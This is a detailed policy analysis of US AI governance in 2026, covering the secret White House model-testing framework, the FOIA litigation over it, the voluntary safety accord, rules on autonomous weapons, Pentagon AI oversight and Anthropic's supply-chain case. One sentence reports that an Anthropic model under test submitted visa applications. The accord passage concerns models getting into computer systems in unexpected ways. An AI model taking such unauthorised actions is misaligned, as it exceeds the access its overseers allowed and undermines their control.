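On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was "complete by the deadline". The Next Web reports that the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models were classified, and that officials would share them with developers only "as appropriate". The framework itself was unclassified, but the official declined to publish it, saying "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

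OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent the White House joint comments. They asked to continue A/B testing, in which a developer compares two versions of a model, without government interference. Developers try out many versions and could not wait 30 days for each one. The White House agreed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The three leading developers thus helped write the terms of their own review. The White House said it was consulting "many more" companies.

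More than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, sent representatives to the White House on 4 August to go through the framework's text, which had met its deadline. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. Officials were also still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations.

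Government advisers told the companies at the meeting that they would not seek to test open-weight models for now. This leaves a large gap, because an open model is harder to control than a closed one with the same hacking ability. Its developer cannot withdraw it or block a dangerous user. Anthropic's tests in June had shown that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. The exemption is easier to defend on practical grounds, because the government has little influence over Chinese developers, and trusted partners gain little from early access to a model that anyone will soon be able to download.

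Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the administration on the day of the announcement. They asked how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix a problem. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their questions closely match the gaps in the order's text. On 10 September, after the 30 days had passed, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the framework.

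### The lawsuit over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that opposes the concentration of presidential power, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On 1 September it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

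The government sent 132 pages within two weeks, but they disclosed almost nothing, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides then agreed in September on a narrower request. The government refused that request too on 30 October, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

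The refusal came with an index, a list that describes each withheld document without disclosing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it. The government withheld all 30 documents, 60 pages in total:

- the framework, seven pages long and dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of the executive order dated 24 May, which the government cited as its only record on legal authority;
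- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, identifying trusted partners whom officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The date on the framework supports the official's statement that it was ready on time. One of the government's reasons for withholding it was the act's first exemption, which protects information properly classified for national security. That is hard to reconcile with the same official's August statement that the framework was unclassified. Either someone classified all or part of it afterwards, or the government applied the exemption too broadly.

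The government also cited an exemption that covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. The protection for deliberations generally applies to drafts and recommendations, not to a finished policy already in use. A claim based on the president's communications would be stronger because it can cover final documents.

The government's third ground was the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Lawyers had told companies in June that this law might protect what they reported to the clearinghouse. The government evidently reads it broadly, which should reassure companies considering reporting flaws to Gold Eagle. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

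### Evidence that officials used the framework

The 28 messages are the best evidence of how partners are selected. The government said it withheld the messages because it had derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. A developer apparently proposes some of its own customers, and officials tell it which ones they have cleared. The order had only directed the two sides to "collaborate" on the choice.

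The earliest messages predate the framework by more than a month and coincide with the staged return of Mythos 5 and the limited preview of GPT-5.6. One is a letter from the Commerce Department, possibly the one that listed the organisations allowed to use Mythos 5. So officials were clearing partners before they had written the procedure for it. The last message is dated 17 September, so the messages continued for at least six weeks after the framework was complete.

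The index does not include the names of the models, and the accompanying letter does not list the participating companies. These records therefore do not show whether the September message concerned a new model or more partners for an old one. They also contain nothing about how long the government kept each model, what its tests found, or whether any developer changed a release because of the tests. If the administration did ask CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, as Hickok reported in June based on news accounts, the public also lost its main source of official test results.

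### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed another voluntary agreement, an accord on AI safety that covers the conduct of AI companies more generally. It has no penalties. Before the text was public, Gold and Talcott (2026) raised doubts about enforcement in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*.

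On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that the task force did not include CISA, although the order had made CISA responsible for much of the same work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), citing a State Department spokesman, reports that the task force took its first action after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications.

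The six companies met the task force on 3 December and agreed to dates for some of their promises. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists the dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

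The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so the accord deals with loss of control, which the order's hacking benchmarks do not measure. But the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". An auditor could therefore find a serious failure that no one has a duty to act on.

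### The argument that this is a licensing system

In an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think-tank, Adam Conner makes the fullest case that several government steps together amount to a licensing system, though he accepts that no single step created one. He returned to the subject in Lawfare in October. In his account, the government decides what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it, and has shown what may happen to a company that displeases it. He concludes that a sensible developer will wait for approval, whatever the order calls the arrangement.

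The claim about standards is the weakest. The order's threshold determines which models qualify for a government preview, and no model has to achieve a particular result before release. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think-tank, made almost the opposite complaint in June. Its paper *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a de facto preapproval regime whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. The framework did not exist then, and companies that have since read it may know more. But if officials can delay a release without a stated standard, a developer is worse off than an ordinary licence applicant, who can at least find out what is required.

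Conner's claim about early access is better supported. The White House's own index, which covers 28 separate messages, describes trusted partners as having clearance from the government. A developer that has submitted its customer list is unlikely to give its model to a customer that officials rejected, though in theory it could.

Conner's evidence on public release comes from Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The government forced one model offline and asked for a delay in releasing the other, so both are good examples of officials controlling a release. However, both cases date from before the framework was complete, so they do not establish that the government has since decided when the public may use a new model.

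Conner's claim that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests describes the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in February. It fits the export controls less well, where officials objected mainly to a weak safeguard. Merely informing the government had not protected Anthropic, so developers could reasonably conclude that they should get explicit approval. That would produce the behaviour Conner describes even if nobody in the government intended a threat.

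### Whether a company could refuse

The administration replies that no law forbids a company to release a model without a preview, and that the order disclaims any power to create such a rule. This is correct, and it is an important difference from a licensing law, under which releasing a model without permission would itself be illegal. Under the order, the government has to find some other power if it wants to intervene, as Lutnick did in June.

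How free a company is to refuse a preview depends on what else it needs from the government. Campus Technology lists federal purchasing, research funding, classified work, export controls and infrastructure programmes as sources of leverage. A developer with large Pentagon contracts and foreign customers is exposed to nearly all of them, while a start-up that sells only to American businesses is exposed to few, though it is also less likely to have a covered model. The label "voluntary" is therefore least accurate for the companies most likely to have covered models. No developer is yet publicly known to have declined a preview and suffered for it, which would be the clearest proof of Conner's argument.

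A formal licence would protect developers in some ways. Courts have held that when the government requires permission for speech, it must set clear standards, decide promptly and allow a quick appeal to a judge. A mandatory licence for AI models might have to meet these conditions if courts treated the models as speech. The White House avoids the conditions by asking companies to cooperate instead of ordering them to. Allen objects that the White House created the process without "legal authority of any kind". This overstates the point, because officials hardly need a statute to invite companies to cooperate, although they would need one if the invitation had become a requirement.

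"Licensing" fairly describes how the government handled Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in late June. Whether it still describes the process depends on what officials have asked of developers since August. The records the government has withheld include those that would settle this.

### What secrecy protects

The security argument for keeping the benchmarks secret partly applies to the threshold too, because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to fall just below it and avoid the designation.

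It is harder to decide whether to publish the names of trusted partners. Publishing them would show foreign spies which organisations to break into to reach an unreleased model. But Conner argues that outsiders could not find out if the government gave a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and refused it to the Democrats, or delayed a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened. An inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees could check the list without making it public.

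Security is a much weaker reason to hide the procedure, which the White House has already shown to more than ten companies. Smaller developers have the most to lose from this secrecy, because they lack the large firms' contacts in Washington and may not learn about the rules until they have a model subject to them.

Secrecy could also help foreign competitors. The senators warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models might persuade businesses and foreign governments to choose Chinese ones. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by a geopolitical analysis firm, made a similar prediction in June about limits on release. A customer in Germany can download a Chinese open-weight model and keep using it, whereas Fable 5 became unavailable overnight. Publishing the procedure would let customers judge how likely another withdrawal is, though it would not remove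 this risk.

### Proposals in Congress

Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose each restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. These conditions would apply to both open-weight and closed models, whatever legal authority the government used. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

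Under such a law, Lutnick could still have acted against Fable 5 within hours, but he would have had to disclose the restriction, and it would have expired unless he renewed it. The condition about the courts matters because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on judicial review, which makes them much harder to challenge. Anthropic, which had the most direct experience of the existing system, had also called in June for a process set by statute.

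Several bills deal with parts of the problem. Conner calls the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act "early attempts" to address it. The Congressional Research Service lists two more. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require developers to evaluate certain systems before deployment, though it is mainly about discrimination, not hacking. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which was only a discussion draft in July, would set rules for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models.

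Congress could also leave the arrangement voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns that this would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the dangers. A mandatory system would close only the first gap, because officials would still have to choose the right tests and have enough time to run them. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

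## July to December 2026: how the Pentagon and intelligence agencies carried out the memorandum

Whether agencies carried out NSPM-11 is harder to establish than whether they carried out the executive order, because Trump allowed them to classify some of the work and they could meet several deadlines by sending a document to the White House. The task the public could most easily check was the revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, due on 3 September. Whether Hegseth issued it is unconfirmed. The best public evidence on the Pentagon's safeguards is *Artificial Intelligence*, an October study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. It found that the office responsible for the safe use of AI had filled three of its ten posts.

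### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon itself selects the targets. Suppose a unit wants to destroy enemy rocket launchers with drones:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A drone that flies to a launcher an operator has marked on a screen is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself and chooses the moment to strike.
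- An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that searches a valley and attacks any launcher it finds is autonomous.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but an operator can stop the attack. The drone in the valley belongs here if a soldier watches through its camera and can call it off in time.

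A weapon can be autonomous without AI. Israel's decades-old Harpy drone circles for up to nine hours, listens for radar signals that match a stored list and attacks their source. It needs only conventional software to do this, according to CSIS's 2022 commentary *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. An AI program that recommends targets to a headquarters, however, is probably outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles.

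Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A commander who sends the drone into an empty desert valley for one hour has already judged the target, the place and the time. Near a town, the same standard might require someone to check every launcher before the drone attacks. The weapon must also stay within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for instructions.

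Senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that realistic tests are planned and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before the weapon enters service, a second approval is needed, with the under secretary for acquisition deciding in place of the research under secretary. This approval requires test results, trained operators, a system for monitoring the weapon in use and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways. The current research under secretary is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic over its refusal to allow Claude in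 such weapons.

Some weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by firing at objects such as missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal means other than physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

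The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to CSIS, no part of the Pentagon had tried to get a weapon through the review by 2022. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, had seen no evidence that this had changed.

### The supposed rule about a human in the loop

In June 2026 a Pentagon official said the military ensured "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and cited Directive 3000.09 in support, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains no such rule. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without a person's approval, and it allows the Pentagon to field such a weapon after the senior review.

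Officers have made this mistake for years. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required "a human within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, said much the same two months later about lethal attacks on people. CSIS corrected both men and pointed out that the policy allowed autonomy in Pelini's kind of work and exempted it from the senior review.

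People outside the Pentagon also thought the 2012 directive was stricter than it was. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch called it the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Kahn rejects this because the directive has never banned any type of weapon. She explains that its ten-year lifespan, which may have made it look like a temporary ban, is standard for Pentagon directives. Some leaders inside the department still treated the review as a barrier to developing any autonomous systems.

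The official quoted in June may have meant only that a person decides to launch each weapon and is responsible for the result. In that sense every weapon has a human in the loop, even a drone that picks its own targets for nine hours after launch. The phrase also obscures how easily current practice could change. Hegseth had assured senators in April that "humans make decisions", but under the directive he would need only the agreement of a few officials to field weapons that select their own targets.

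### What experts wanted changed

Few specialists called for a new directive. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that its drafters had made it adaptable to new technology. He was not very worried about another revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That is a good reason to expect careful testing, but a reliable weapon can still attack people a human would have spared.

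Just Security wanted the Pentagon to clarify how precisely an operator must define a "specific target group". The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Suppose a scout finds such a formation, a commander approves an attack, and the tanks scatter in the 20 minutes before a swarm of drones arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may find and attack the tanks individually. If they may, the software is selecting which tanks count as part of the group the commander approved, and the weapon is effectively autonomous even if it isn't called that.

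The definitions also overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select targets, but semi-autonomous if it is "intended" to attack only what an operator has selected. Altius drones, made by the defence company Anduril, seem to fit both. They can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A drone like this needs no senior review as long as the Pentagon does not intend it to act alone in any of its modes. Commanders must get approval before they use it differently, but the technical change might only be a new setting.

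Before the last revision, CSIS had asked whether the senior officials would have to review a weapon again each time its AI model was retrained. The 2023 text requires a new review if the algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. This rule is sensible for a single big change but works less well for a model that engineers retrain every month, because each update may be too small to require a review even if the weapon behaves very differently after a year.

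The largest gap concerns AI used before anyone fires a weapon. Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Early in the war, American forces hit an Iranian girls' school by mistake, reportedly because outdated data listed it as a military site. NOTUS does not report that an AI system chose the school. But planning software could turn such an error into a recommended target within seconds, and the directive's weapons-testing requirements would probably not apply to that software. Just Security wanted the revision to specify where AI agents that plan operations fit under the directive.

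Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons, so better definitions alone would not have satisfied it. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth asking what the Pentagon was considering, and had received no reply when NOTUS published its article. Gallego feared that removing people from decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expected any policy to be out of date within six months, which supports the yearly reviews that Trump ordered.

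### The September and October deadlines

Trump gave Hegseth little guidance on the revision. NSPM-11 calls for the Pentagon to deliberately adopt AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities", and most of the 2023 text already supports this. Hegseth could have met the requirement with small edits, or used the revision to shorten the senior review or widen its exemptions.

It is unconfirmed which of these he did, or whether he issued a revision at all. The trade publication DefenseScoop covered the Pentagon's new rules on AI-assisted software in mid-September and its planned drone command in early December without mentioning a revised directive. This is weak evidence that none existed, since neither article was about the directive. Until a new text is found, the 2023 version is the best guide to the Pentagon's rules.

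The status of the other tasks is also unconfirmed. The most important is the governance policy for AI in national security systems, due on 3 September, because it was to replace the bans and precautions that Biden had imposed. Trump wanted the policy to be as consistent as possible with the budget office's rules for civilian agencies, known as M-25-21. Those rules, from April 2025, require agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact purposes, assess its likely effects and ensure that people can oversee it. A policy that followed them closely would restore some of the precautions that lapsed in June. But Trump added "to the extent appropriate", so officials writing the policy could leave out whatever they thought unsuitable for military or intelligence work.

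Officials could have met some deadlines without any public sign. The computing roadmap was an internal plan, the testing methods went to White House advisers first, and officials had to take only a first step on the reserve of outside experts by 3 October.

The training curriculum is easier to check. Officials had to "develop and implement" it by 3 October, so some staff should have started training by then. Updated purchasing rules would also eventually appear in the contracts that agencies offer. The Pentagon had already brought in eight suppliers for its classified networks a month before the memorandum, so the arrival of several companies' models on those networks would not show that anyone had changed the rules because of NSPM-11.

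### AI-assisted software

On 31 August the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a 37-page software instruction, which took effect on 8 September. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes it as encouraging staff to write software with AI while holding them fully responsible for the results. The article does not mention NSPM-11, although Davies signed the instruction three days before the memorandum's first deadlines.

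Developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input". They must check it for security flaws, subtle errors and copyright problems before adding it to a program, and run the same tests on it as on human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. For example, if an AI agent rewrites the code that keeps a drone inside its permitted area, an engineer must approve the new version before the Pentagon uses it.

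Teams must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used, so investigators can trace faults. They may not enter non-public code into outside AI services that the Pentagon hasn't approved. The Pentagon wants suppliers of approved services to guarantee by contract that they will not train public models on government data.

Some of this closely matches the memorandum's pillar of assurance. Before deploying any AI-enabled capability, the responsible organisation must set requirements for its risks and check that it performs well enough. After deployment, the organisation must monitor the system in use. But each organisation sets its own requirements, so two commands could test the same program differently, which NSPM-11's common testing methods were meant to prevent.

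### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth began to centralise the Pentagon's drone programmes in the summer. In a memo reported on 2 July, he ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems who would report directly to the department's leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, he announced a new headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes its purpose as combining and improving military drone operations. The command would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

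Hegseth put a team called Project Agincourt in charge of setting up the command within a year. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. On 30 November West and his deputy sent senior leaders a one-page memo with these dates, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

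| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Send instructions to the armed forces, and direct the services on careers in robotics | 4 December 2026 |
| Consult Congress on the command's powers over purchasing and other matters that usually belong to the services | 31 December 2026 |
| Send Trump the choice for the command's first permanent commander | 7 January 2027 |
| Reach initial operating capability | 1 October 2027 |

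A new combatant command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. West and his deputy wrote that if Congress did not pass the legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could probably set up a headquarters and assign it staff this way, but he could not delegate purchasing powers he does not have.

Vincent's account of the memo does not mention NSPM-11, and NSPM-11 does not call for the command, but both are supposed to get new technology to the forces faster. The command would also make the missing revision of Directive 3000.09 more important. The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems, and an operator who controls a swarm of them cannot approve each attack. The Pentagon could then either send more weapons through the senior review or rely on the vague term "specific target group" to avoid it.

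### The auditors' study of Pentagon AI

The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for the GAO study in a report on the 2025 defence bill. The auditors began in September 2024 and published their results on 14 October 2026. They examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach dates from ethical principles the department adopted in February 2020, and a 2022 plan divides the work into 64 tasks.

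The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads this work. Its head reported to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon placed the office under Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The change put the office one level further from Hegseth. It also made Michael responsible both for advancing new technology and for the office that is supposed to make sure AI is safe.

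A 2023 decision authorised ten Responsible AI posts in the office, including an ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three were filled in February 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), GAO thought the office unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was reorganising. In April 2026, four years after the Pentagon wrote the plan, 29 of its 64 tasks were still incomplete.

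A council meant to coordinate Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on guidance for generative AI. During that time, four Pentagon organisations had problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble finding out how others were overseeing AI while it set up its own system. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets, and the auditors warned that it could lapse again.

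The auditors also surveyed ten organisations, including all the armed services in the Pentagon, about one AI project each. These are the main results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Set up oversight bodies in their guidance, or taken steps to | 9 of 10 organisations |
| Taken steps to require oversight activities in their guidance | 7 of 10 organisations |
| No project requirements matched the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets | 4 of 10 projects |
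| Unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output | 3 of 10 projects |

The last two results appear in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects included target recognition and a weapon meant to see through camouflage. The ten projects show that an organisation can have an oversight body on paper while a particular project lacks the matching requirements. They cannot show how common these failings are, because they were hand-picked and the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026.

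Two complaints bear directly on NSPM-11. The Marine Corps said the tools for checking AI were not available on classified networks, where the Pentagon was adding frontier models as fast as it could. The Air Force said it could not see enough of the data and algorithms inside suppliers' proprietary models. Trump's rule on suppliers' control does not require suppliers to show the Pentagon how their models work.

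GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older AI recommendations that were still open. One of these was to set a timetable for defining who belongs to the department's AI workforce. According to GAO's record of that recommendation, the Pentagon agreed only in part, planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish.

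The Pentagon accepted both new recommendations by email, but this does not guarantee that it will carry them out. It had already authorised the seven posts that it left empty.

### What the study means for the memorandum's promises

Trump promised in NSPM-11 that agencies would test AI rigorously and that commanders would answer for its lawful use. The study measures the system that was supposed to carry out these promises, but its figures on staff and unfinished tasks come from before June, so they don't show whether agencies and commanders did what he promised.

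The results on assurance are poor. NSPM-11 requires every system to be controllable, which it defines to include monitoring. Organisations responsible for three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the output. They might still check it occasionally, but they could hardly show that they met the definition. Directive 3000.09 has a related weakness because it requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the 2022 plan, and the Pentagon had left nearly half of that plan unfinished.

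The Pentagon's AI can still be tested despite the shortage of ethics staff, because the armed services and the department's operational testing office also have duties under the directive. Trump also told the NSA to draw up common methods for AI. Three people in a central office, or even ten, could not have tested 378 uses of AI themselves. Their job is to supply methods and tools so that each command does not have to invent its own. Without them, the quality of testing depends on how much each command knows and cares about AI.

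Accountability is harder to judge. A commander can be legally responsible for an AI system without understanding it, but that responsibility means little in practice if nobody has recorded how the system behaved. The Pentagon had also changed what it meant by responsible use. The GAO study notes that under Hegseth's January strategy, Responsible AI was to involve models free from suppliers' limits on lawful military use. This extended the term beyond the ethical principles of 2020, which concerned how the military should restrain itself, to the limits that suppliers could set.

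### The supplier clauses

No contract termination or waiver under NSPM-11's supplier clauses has been confirmed. A company that lost a contract would have a reason to announce it or sue. Waivers are easier to keep quiet, because agency heads report them only to two presidential advisers.

The duty to end contracts covers only suppliers to Pentagon, intelligence and other national security systems, because Trump tied it to the parts of a 2014 law that define those systems. The Treasury could therefore probably use Anthropic's Mythos in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse without a waiver, if the work ran on ordinary civilian systems. The NSA, which was using the same model in the summer, would be more likely to need a waiver, but only if the Pentagon had found that Anthropic showed a repeated pattern of conduct against the policy.

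The Pentagon could keep Anthropic out without the clauses, because one of its two supply-chain risk designations survived in court. After the California court ruled against the government in August, Michael wrote on X that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was right about the designation before the appeals court in Washington, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing.

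The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a risk covered by the law. Judge Henderson, who had called the designation an overreach at the hearing, dissented.

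On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, preferably by the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with the California decision.

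If the Pentagon can exclude a company without showing ill will, an honest disagreement over terms may be enough to exclude any supplier. NSPM-11 also forbids suppliers from being able to disable a system, whatever their reasons. But the memorandum requires a repeated pattern of conduct before an agency must end a contract, whereas the Pentagon designated Anthropic after a single failed negotiation.

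Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch. But three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. Unless the court acted in the following two weeks, the designation was still in force and the rehearing request still pending in early December.

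### AI in the 2027 defence bill

The Senate's version of the annual defence policy bill would put some limits on military AI into law. In June it contained these provisions, as NOTUS reports:

- a ban on using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon;
- a ban on using AI to track people or groups in the United States whose activities the Constitution protects;
- a ban on using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment";
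- some of Directive 3000.09's testing requirements for fully autonomous weapons;
- a duty to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, and to share details of AI safety tests.

The bans on nuclear decisions and tracking resemble two that Biden adopted in 2024 and Trump repealed in NSPM-11. The ban on tracking would not stop agencies from buying and combining Americans' records for reasons unrelated to their protected activities, a practice that was part of Anthropic's concern.

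The bill's provision on planning attacks would go further than the Pentagon's own policy by applying Directive 3000.09's standard of "appropriate" human judgement to planning software, which the directive probably does not cover. But the bill does not explain what "appropriate" means there. A planner who spends ten seconds on each of a thousand recommended targets has exercised some judgement, and the Pentagon could argue that this was enough in a fast-moving war.

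Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions, argues that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Horowitz is not worried about the revision of the directive, but he too thinks Congress should write into law that people have the central role in decisions about force. The reporting duty may be more useful than either the bans or the standard, because Congress would learn of failures as they happened, whereas the GAO study took two years.

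The House passed its version of the bill in July, but the Senate never passed its version, which contained these provisions. Negotiators from both chambers were finishing a compromise text in early December, and it is unclear how many of the Senate's June provisions they kept.
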